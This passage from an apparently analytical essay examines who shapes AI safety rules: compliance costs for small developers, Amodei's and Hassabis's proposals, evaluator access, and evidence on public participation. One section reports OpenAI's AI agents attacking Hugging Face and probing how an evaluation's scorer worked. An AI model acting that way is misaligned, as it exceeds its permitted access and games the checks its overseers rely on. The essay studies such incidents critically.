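The website study compares the same sites a few weeks apart, so its short-run result is hard to explain by anything but the law. The app study relies more on timing over a longer period. If Google removed neglected apps in the same months, the effect would look much the same as developers leaving, so the app study's figure of a third is less secure than the website study's 15%.

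There are good reasons to doubt that AI safety rules would have the same effect. The GDPR applied to almost everyone, including a student with one app, while the Californian and New York laws exempt small firms from their main duties. The GDPR also restricted the personal data that many apps and vendors relied on for revenue, so it reduced their income as well as adding paperwork. And a company that has spent $140 million on a model will try harder to keep selling it than the maker of a free app, who loses almost nothing by deleting it.

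The websites' behaviour seems likely to carry over to AI, though. They dropped small vendors because the websites were liable and well-known vendors felt safer. An employer choosing hiring software has the same reason to prefer a vendor with extensive compliance records, so a small vendor could lose business even if the AI law exempts it.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of companies leaving because of an AI safety rule. In a survey of 113 European AI start-ups published in December 2022 by the German initiative appliedAI, 16% said they were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. These firms were describing their intentions under a draft law that they had reason to complain about. Large companies have held products back from Europe without being forced out of the field. Meta, for example, said in July 2024 that it would not release a new version of its Llama model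 there because the rules were unpredictable.

Mergers do not supply the missing evidence on whether regulation drives small developers out. Cohere's agreement with Aleph Alpha may reflect the price of chips, a shortage of staff or a wish to win government contracts, all of which would have existed without the AI Act. To attribute closures or sales to a rule, a researcher would look for more of them just above its threshold than just below it, starting when the rule took effect. Only a few dozen companies are anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so such a study could easily miss a real effect.

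### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

The dispute over fixed costs became public on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for "frontier AI legislation": risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would be one of the first companies bound by such a law.

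Under the proposals, government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this "close to a license to train". A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one.

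David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses are building. He had made the same charge before. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly favors Sacks, he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" and warned in August 2026 that models would have to queue for tests like drivers at an American licensing office.

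He is right that the same audit or queue burdens a smaller company more, since a start-up with one product has nothing new to sell while it waits. But he is wrong about which companies the essay's proposal would cover. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies, not smaller ones. Parekh adds that Amodei wants to strengthen California's and New York's laws, both of which reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A firm that adapts a model to sort its own invoices is far below that threshold.

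The essay does leave room for suspicion, because Amodei proposes no values for the capability thresholds for blocking a model and would have a qualified agency set them. Sacks also says that Anthropic's lobbyists are asking Congress for something broader than the essay proposes. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, an opinion piece that sides with Sacks, repeats his claim that they want the limit set at 10²⁵ operations. It puts current frontier models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, so a limit of 10²⁷ would be enough if the aim were only to cover frontier models.

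If the claim is true, it is a serious point against Anthropic, because a limit of 10²⁵ without a revenue test would cover many companies that nobody would call frontier developers. Sacks adds that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". Whether it would depends on the bill's definitions, which matter more to small firms than anything in Amodei's essay. The start-up would inherit nothing under a rule like the EU's one-third guideline, but it might inherit everything under a law that counted the original training together with any later changes.

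Other critics, including Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, accuse Anthropic of lobbying for minimal oversight despite what the essays say, Diario TI reports. The article also mentions a draft bill from Anthropic, which became known in October and would have overridden state laws. Amodei wrote in the November essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further. Sacks's and Bullock's criticisms could be compatible if Anthropic wants light requirements that apply to many companies, but they cannot both be right about how heavy the regulation would be.

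Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects even to a law that covers only frontier AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises his view that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and keep others out. The added cost alone is unlikely to keep newcomers out. A newcomer that trains with 10²⁷ operations spends about $1.4 billion on the assumptions used earlier, and another $5 million will not stop it. Officials with the power to refuse permission to train could, especially if they rely on today's leading companies for advice.

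OhmyNews suspects a different target, noting that the essay appeared just as Google's Gemini 4 models were said to outperform Claude. Salop and Scheffman's condition is harder to satisfy against Google, which can pay for an audit as easily as Anthropic can. But a waiting period would slow whichever company was ahead or catching up fastest. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that influenced Amodei, and the rule would have the same effect whatever his motive.

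### How charities pay for their place

Charities and unions also have fixed costs. Somebody has to read the draft whether the group has five staff or five hundred, and a charity cannot recover the expense by raising its prices.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years earlier. The figures cover every digital issue and come from the EU's lobbying register, where companies report their own spending. The EU's yearly grant to the consumer body ANEC is less than 1% of the industry's spending. But spending is a poor guide to influence, since a well-timed letter costs very little and a company can waste a large budget.

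Some parts of civil society also have a lot of money. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years, under the name Humanity AI, for work on AI's effects on people and society. Donors decide which subjects get this money, and a donor who worries about extinction may choose not to fund a group that helps rejected job applicants.

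Developers and their foundations also pay for some of the independent work. Google.org funded Faveri and colleagues' study of how to make AI rules fit together, and two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group. The authors disclose the funding and declare no conflict of interest. Their conclusion that rules should overlap more is not suspect, since a small exporter benefits from that as much as Google does. It is harder to know which studies nobody proposed because no company would fund them.

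The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to bring companies and civil society together. Access Now said it supported dialogue but had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition systems that allow mass surveillance, and the partnership was unlikely to support such a ban.

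That is one member's judgment, and most non-profit members stayed. They may have had more influence than Access Now did, or less to lose by remaining. A group with a small staff has to consider what else it could do with the time, and Access Now could campaign for its ban without Amazon's agreement. But its departure cost the partnership a critic and made the remaining members look more contented than the field as a whole. Reporters Without Borders had the same effect when it walked out of the drafting of the EU code.

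Legal costs can also drain a small group. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, received one and accused the company of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had good reason to ask who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog that also received a subpoena, said that insurers then refused to cover his organisation. OpenAI may have had a proper legal purpose, but a subpoena can occupy a tiny charity for months even if it takes a large company's lawyers only an afternoon.

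### Testing by permission

Independent evaluators cannot buy access to models, so they depend on developers to grant it. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer decides who may test it, for how long and with which safeguards switched off.

Outside testers' access to models can shrink quickly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, though some had months to test GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts may be accurate. An automated test can repeat known questions in hours, but a person looking for a new kind of failure still needs time.

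Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use discourage safety research, because a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave without the company's permission can lose their account or be sued. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since a university group can download one and test it without asking anybody. A rule that drove small open-weight developers out of the field would therefore also deprive outside evaluators of the models they can examine most freely.

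In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has since begun doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the promise but thinks the companies have not fully kept it. He writes that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, and that full access turns out to be expensive and annoying. He also asks who will audit the companies' risk reports. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another for its own use.

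METR recently used such access to report on Anthropic. According to Diario TI, it found that Anthropic's rate of progress in capabilities had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. METR was able to publish a finding that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. However, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of material they cannot check, and METR needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next report.

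Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks the whole arrangement is too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. He objects in particular to Amodei's comparison of METR to bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), while METR can only publish its findings or leave.

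In his November essay, Amodei proposes a partial solution. He says self-regulation is not enough and calls for laws that would require embedded evaluators and give regulators the power to block a model. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not depend on a developer to invite it back. Until a legislature passes such a law, Karpf's description is still accurate, and a developer can end the arrangement when it likes.

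Funding can also raise doubts about independence. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. Other evaluators get part of their income from contracts with the developers they test. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with OpenAI's money. It did not disclose the funding clearly until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

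Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set for checking. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, and nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. But a safety test funded the same way would leave the public relying on a verbal promise. Refusing all such money is a cleaner solution, but few groups can afford it, and those that do will depend on the foundations that fund them instead.

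Amodei's plan to license outside testers would raise Leland's problem here too. A licence could keep out testers who are incompetent or who tell clients what they want to hear. But if it also required a large security staff, expensive insurance and several years of work inside frontier laboratories, it would exclude a university group with a new way of finding hiring bias, while testers that developers already know would qualify easily.

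## Whether wider participation improves safety decisions

Keeping small developers, charities and outside testers in the field costs money, and listening to them takes time. Both are easier to justify if these groups improve safety decisions.

Suppose a company has built a model that suggests drug doses to hospital nurses and must decide whether to release it. A good safety decision, whether or not people like it, would find the hazards that matter, such as wrong doses for small children, and estimate fairly accurately how often they occur. It would also choose a measure that nurses can follow, and it would come before the hospital starts using the model. A panel fails if it lists every hazard a year after release, or if it gets the risk right but asks for a check that no ward has the staff to do.

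Outsiders could improve a company's safety decisions if they have information it lacks, make different mistakes or have different interests. A children's nurse may know that staff on a busy ward often enter a child's weight in the wrong unit. A university team may know no more than the company's own testers but make different mistakes because it wrote its own test cases. A patients' group gains nothing from an early launch, so it has no commercial reason to play down a doubtful result. Few outsiders offer all three. A rival company may have useful information but also want early launches, while the patients' group may know little about software.

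### Why ten insiders may be little better than three

A short calculation shows how much it helps when judges' errors are independent. Suppose several judges estimate how often the model suggests a dangerous dose. They are equally accurate and unbiased (none tends to guess too high or too low). Each judge's error has a variance, or average squared size, of 1. Any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if one judge's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if all the judges make the same error.

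The error of the average is the sum of the judges' errors divided by n, the number of judges. The variance of that sum contains a 1 for each judge and an r for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by n² gives:

Variance of the average = [n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = r + (1 − r)/n

The second term shrinks as the group grows. The first term stays the same, because it comes from mistakes that the judges share.

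| Number of judges | Variance if r = 0.6 | Variance if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A developer's own staff use the same tests and read the same internal reports, so the correlation between their errors is probably closer to the one in the middle column. Going from three of them to ten barely reduces the variance, and even a thousand could not bring it below 0.60. Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 would have a lower variance than that. These correlations are invented for illustration, and nobody appears to have measured them among people who judge AI safety.

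Adding one outsider can reduce a group's error much more than adding another insider. If three insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 add a fourth insider, the variance of their average estimate falls from 0.73 to 0.70. If they instead add an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs, it falls to 0.48. A less accurate outsider still improves a simple average as long as her error variance is below about 5.1, meaning a typical error about 2.3 times an insider's. Above that limit, she makes the average worse unless the group gives her estimate less weight.

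Bias is more dangerous because adding more people with the same bias does not remove it. If ten outsiders' estimates have a correlation of 0.2, their average has a variance of 0.28. But if the outsiders all tend to overestimate the danger by 1, about the size of an insider's typical error, the expected squared error of that average is 0.28 + 1² = 1.28. The company would do better to ask one unbiased insider. Averaging also fails to remove the shared bias of ten insiders who all want to launch. In a mixed group the two biases may partly cancel, but they will rarely be the same size.

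Only one person has to notice a hazard for a group to find it, so averaging is the wrong model for this task. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting the mistake with children's weights, and their chances are independent, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance stays at 50%. A nurse with no training in statistics might therefore be little help with the estimate but essential for finding the hazard. Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to check.

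### What happened in environmental decisions

Real committees argue, bargain and vote instead of averaging their guesses. The best evidence on how this affects decisions comes from American environmental policy, where agencies have involved residents and campaign groups for decades.

Beierle (2002), in *The Quality of Stakeholder‐Based Decisions*, analysed 239 published case studies on subjects such as cleaning up a polluted site or managing a forest. According to his 2000 discussion paper of the same title, his team screened more than 1,800 case studies and scored the ones they kept on over 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high.

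The team judged the quality of each decision on eight criteria. Some were comparisons with a likely alternative, such as whether the decision was more cost-effective, or whether it left some participants better off and none worse off. Others were about what the public had contributed, such as information, technical analysis or new ideas. The team found enough evidence to score 172 cases, of which 117 (68%) scored high, 24 medium and 31 low. Participants added information in 49 of the 58 cases where the team could judge this, and contributed to the technical analysis in 44 of 70.

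One of the successes was at Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, where a citizens' task force helped plan the clean-up. The US Department of Energy credited the group with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion. Such figures are rare, though. The team could judge cost-effectiveness in only 18 cases, and half scored high.

Cases with more demanding kinds of participation scored high more often. About half of those with public meetings did, compared with 63% of those with advisory committees that did not seek consensus, 69% of those with committees that did, and 81% of those with negotiation or mediation. Critics had feared that people who have to reach a deal would sacrifice the science. Beierle suggests that participants who distrust each other examine each other's evidence more closely. But he points out that these processes were often longer and better funded and attracted more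 committed people, so consensus may not fully explain the higher scores.

The participants were also better qualified than the term "the public" suggests. They had little technical or issue-related expertise in only about 15% of the cases with information on their backgrounds. One group advising the utility Northern States Power included two physicists and a university biologist. In terms of the formula, many of these outsiders were probably not much less accurate than the insiders.

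The study has no comparison group of similar decisions made without the public. For 72 of the 172 cases, the quality score is based on a single criterion. The team also assumed that some public input was better than none, so a case could score high because residents supplied information, even if the information didn't change the decision.

Authors may also prefer to write about successes. Beierle checked for this by separating out cases whose authors had been closely involved or had chosen the case to illustrate success or failure. Of those, 73% scored high, compared with 68% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is reassuring about author bias, but the check cannot detect failures that nobody wrote about.

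### What the National Research Council concluded

In 2008 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed Beierle's data along with many other studies. *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), the announcement of its report, says that participation is more likely to improve the quality of decisions than to undermine it. It also says that officials who consult people as a formality increase distrust of government.

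The National Academies' chapter *The Effects of Public Participation* covers the few experiments on the subject. In one, researchers asked people how much they would pay to plant trees to offset carbon emissions, and randomly chose some of them to discuss the question in small groups first. Those who had a discussion considered more issues and relied less on their existing attitudes, but the average amount they would pay did not change.

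Laura Langbein compared eight rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated with affected groups with six it made in the usual way. The 152 participants she questioned rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. However, opponents challenged both types of rule in court equally often. The ratings may also reflect a "halo effect", where people who enjoyed the process think better of everything about it.

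An experiment by Joseph Arvai shows why approval is a poor measure of a decision's quality. He gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a spacecraft, but told some that experts had planned the mission and others that the public had helped plan it. The second group supported the decision more.

People's behaviour can also differ from what they report. In 20 estuaries in a national joint-planning programme, participants reported more trust and more effective policies than people in ten other estuaries, but they did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have taken on harder cases, or it may have increased goodwill more than cooperation.

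The evidence for inviting more kinds of people is weaker than the evidence for working with them longer. In William Leach's review of 25 studies of the US Forest Service, ten studies named broad participation as a key to success and six counted against it. Twelve named a comprehensive and sustained process as a key, and none counted against that. The National Research Council warned that researchers who favour participation are more likely to study it. It still concluded that participation helps on average, though results vary a lot and it sometimes does harm.

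*Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the report's statement that the "power to define the questions to be addressed" is critical. If the company with the drug-dose model asks nurses only whether the screen is easy to read, it may never hear about the mistakes with children's weights.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the decision. More than 80% of Beierle's cases concerned a particular site or area, and the residents knew things about it that officials did not. Nurses and recruiters have similar knowledge of how people use a model at work, but few members of the public know much about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The environmental evidence therefore supports consulting people about a hospital or hiring system more strongly than consulting them about a frontier model's dangerous capabilities.

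### How commercial conflict slows a committee

Wider participation can also delay decisions. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, as it changed from a mostly academic group into a commercially important one.

In his 2010 draft, Simcoe measured the effect using a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on each committee's email list with addresses ending in .com or .net. He compared proposals that became standards with documents that the same committees published without endorsing. Both go through the same publication process, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that is not a standard. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Commercial participation rose by 30 points between 1993 and 2003, which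 implies about 234 extra days.

His other methods give roughly 4 to 12 days per point, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The email addresses are only a rough guide to commercial interest. Still, the study is good evidence that committees slow down when their members stand to gain from different outcomes. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which delayed the European standard on quality management, looks similar.

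The newcomers who slowed the internet committees were companies, so people should be cautious about blaming charities for delay. However, standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, relative to unendorsed documents, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that academic and non-profit authors have less to trade, because a company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, while a university group may care about only one.

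Some delay is useful. In Simcoe's model, members improve their proposals while they argue, but they keep arguing after further improvement is no longer worth the wait. In earlier drafts, he found that slower standards received more citations. Those standards may have been better, or important standards may simply attract both arguments and citations. Compatibility standards are also a special case, because much of their value comes from everybody using the same one. A safety standard that everybody uses can still miss the main hazard, so extra months of argument might be worth more for safety standards.

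### Asking the public how a model should behave

There have been few direct tests of participation in AI. The best known began in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to help write a model's principles. They trained the model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution.

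For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements that had support across groups with different opinions, combined and reworded them into a constitution, and trained a model on it. They compared this model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic wrote.

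The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. It did about as well on the researchers' other tests, which covered language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Public input may therefore have made the model fairer.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the result points towards a more democratic way of training models, but objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for agreement across groups, but a minority too small to show up as a group in the votes could still lose every time. The researchers also had a good deal of influence, because they decided which proposals meant the same thing and how to word them.

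It is harder to know whether the public's principles caused the improvement. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution. In its tests, models followed principles about what to avoid fairly well but struggled with principles about what to do, which people in the study tended to prefer. A public process can therefore choose a principle that has little effect on the model, and the participants would not find out unless somebody tested it.

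In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge answers to contested questions, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that the participants' views mostly matched the Model Spec and that it changed some passages where they did not. As with Anthropic's experiment, the developer chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Neither project tested whether public input helps a company judge dangerous capabilities.

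### What outside testers have found

Outsiders who test systems have a better record than those who advise on principles. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) distinguish audits by a developer's own staff, by contractors it pays, and by independent groups with no contract. They want independent groups to have more access under EU law, partly because contractors may tell clients what they want to hear. One example of harm they give is a system in Rotterdam that frequently labelled immigrants as welfare fraudsters.

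Another of their examples, bias in commercial face recognition, led to one of the few before-and-after studies of an audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

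Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was still 31% and Kairos's was 23%. The first audit therefore probably caused much of the improvement at the companies it covered, though five companies are too few to be sure. The auditors supplied new information by building a more varied set of photographs, and the publicity gave the companies a reason to act on it.

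This kind of error was easy to demonstrate because anyone with suitable photographs could send them to the systems and count the wrong answers. Hartmann and colleagues argue that many audits require more than querying a system and observing its outputs, and that auditors may need to see the model and its training data. Sometimes a company or public body lets researchers see only documents, in which case they will probably repeat any mistakes the documents contain.

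### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows what outsiders can add after an incident. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The public therefore learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents. The dates do not prove that the disclosure led OpenAI to them, and OpenAI might have found them anyway. But Hugging Face had information about its own systems that OpenAI lacked. It also had different interests, because its users needed to know about the breach. A developer that detects a problem only on its own computers has a reason to wait until it understands what happened.

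On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems, published reports on an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

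This interpretation affects what a developer should do next. If the agents had wanted the answers, protecting them better might be enough, but if they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, the developer also has to examine how its training rewards that behaviour. Outsiders gave the public a second reading of the evidence, though it was only partly independent because records of the agents' behaviour would have come largely from OpenAI. If those records were incomplete, METR and OpenAI could have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

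It is harder to show that the outside reports changed OpenAI's decisions. On 18 August, eight days before the reports came out, the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood may have told OpenAI earlier what they were finding, but the published reports cannot explain the pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company started its largest planned training run on 28 August, two days after publication.

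The effect on other people's decisions is a little clearer. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He could hardly have done so if the breach had stayed private. The breach may also have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to make their promises about embedded evaluators that month, but there were also several other incidents and a wider debate about slowing AI development at the time.

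### Speed, secrecy, expertise and compromise

People who prefer a small expert group can accept much of this evidence and still object that AI moves too fast for wide consultation. One reply is that different groups can make different decisions. Fort suggests that a small club of like-minded countries should set safety thresholds for frontier models, while a worldwide committee would suit shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers. Outsiders can also review an urgent decision afterwards. OpenAI, for example, did not have to wait for METR before it contained its agents. Later review is much less useful when a decision cannot be reversed, so consultation has to come before a step like releasing an open-weight model, even if it delays the release.

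Secrecy is a stronger objection for some hazards. A detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself help someone build one, and a company that publishes an unrepaired security flaw invites attacks. Developers can give the details to a few vetted testers and publish only the conclusions. That is sensible, but the formula shows a drawback of vetting. If only people who have worked at frontier laboratories pass, their errors will probably resemble the developer's. Secrecy is no reason to exclude a union from tests for hiring bias. Outside investigators published useful accounts of the Hugging Face breach less than six weeks after the victim's disclosure.

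Expertise is scarce as well. If the same few dozen specialists advise every committee, they have less time to test models, and the committees will tend to make the same mistakes. Less expert participants can often contribute if somebody pays for technical help. Beierle compares two polluted sites in the early 1980s. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the US Environmental Protection Agency kept tight control of the agenda, and residents with little technical support felt "ignorant and overwhelmed" and contributed little. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, residents joined a consensus-based forum, hired a technical adviser and took part in the analysis. The forum settled years of argument over whether to burn the contaminated material. Two cases are too few to show that the adviser made the difference, and paying for advice will not make a charity's staff experts in a field such as virology.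 But such advice costs little compared with most AI projects.

A wide group may also agree on a weak decision. The National Academies' chapter quotes a warning from Beierle and a co-author that some intensive processes reached consensus by "leaving out participants or ignoring issues". In Clark County, Nevada, some of the people who negotiated a plan to protect wildlife habitat acknowledged that they had at times compromised the biological ideal, though they thought the result was the best possible outcome. Beierle replies that critics should compare such deals with what agencies actually do, since agencies are subject to party politics and lobbying. For many AI decisions, the realistic alternative is a decision made by a developer that wants to sell the model.

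That reply does not make every compromise acceptable. If a developer thinks a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause mass deaths and a charity thinks it is 5%, settling on 3% may be a reasonable way to combine their estimates. It would be much less reasonable for them to agree to a weaker limit on that risk in exchange for a better complaints procedure. A regulator could let the group estimate the risk and design the tests, but publish any dissenting estimates and set the limit itself.

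## Rules written by the largest developers, and how others responded

Leaving the final limit to a regulator works only where a regulator exists. Congress has not given any American agency the job of setting that limit for frontier models, and three of the largest developers plan to write shared safety rules themselves.

People who had no part in writing a rule may doubt its purpose even if they don't object to its wording. Some will refuse to follow it, form a rival body or go to court. In 1980, for example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law, was considering whether to allow plastic tubes around wires. Makers of steel tubes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic tubes, sued the largest steel-tube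 maker, Allied Tube, and won in the Supreme Court in 1988. The jury had found that Allied Tube subverted the process, even though it acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe.

A developer can sincerely worry about safety and also want to keep out a competitor. But excluded companies can also exaggerate their complaints. A firm that dislikes the cost of a test may complain about who wrote it instead, so it helps to ask whether the firm would accept the same test from someone else.

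### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wanted the US to set up a standards body that would test the most capable models for cyber, biological and other serious risks. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Industry would probably pay most of the cost, and the federal government would supervise.

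California and New York use computing power to decide which models their laws cover. Hassabis would instead use scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that the new body would choose and update. This could cover a small but capable model that falls below a computing-power threshold. The body, rather than a legislature, would also decide whose models have to be tested. Models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

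Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that he had discussed the plan with virtually every major AI laboratory and several chief executives, including Amodei (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). He had also briefed the Trump administration and European officials, according to Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Neither article mentions small developers, unions or consumer groups among the people he spoke to.

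TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day, while Altman preferred an international forum modelled on the UN's nuclear agency.

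The White House was soon reviewing a proposal similar to Hassabis's, but a draft executive order then stalled. 李 reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If so, the government had left this public function to the companies, at least for the time being, and they had not simply seized it.

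The three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By 24 September they had a tentative name for it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and spell out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary promises.

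The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for all the work. The group also had not settled who could join. Meta and most open-source developers were not expected to face assessment in the first round, but could later if their models became capable enough.

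Candidates for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. They would bring government experience from both parties. None of the people 李 lists is from a union or a consumer group, though the list was provisional.

By early December 2026, neither the companies nor any established news outlet had reported a launch. An October claim that the authority had started work appeared only on a news aggregator, so the authority is best treated as a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave a target of the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the launch is not yet late.

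The developers already have one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum does not certify anyone. According to 李, a person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The new authority could avoid that criticism by doing what the forum does not, such as withdrawing a member's certificate, but nobody has said it will have such powers.

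### What the plan takes from the brokers' regulator

Hassabis and the three companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It is private and gets most of its money from the firms it regulates, but it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

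| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
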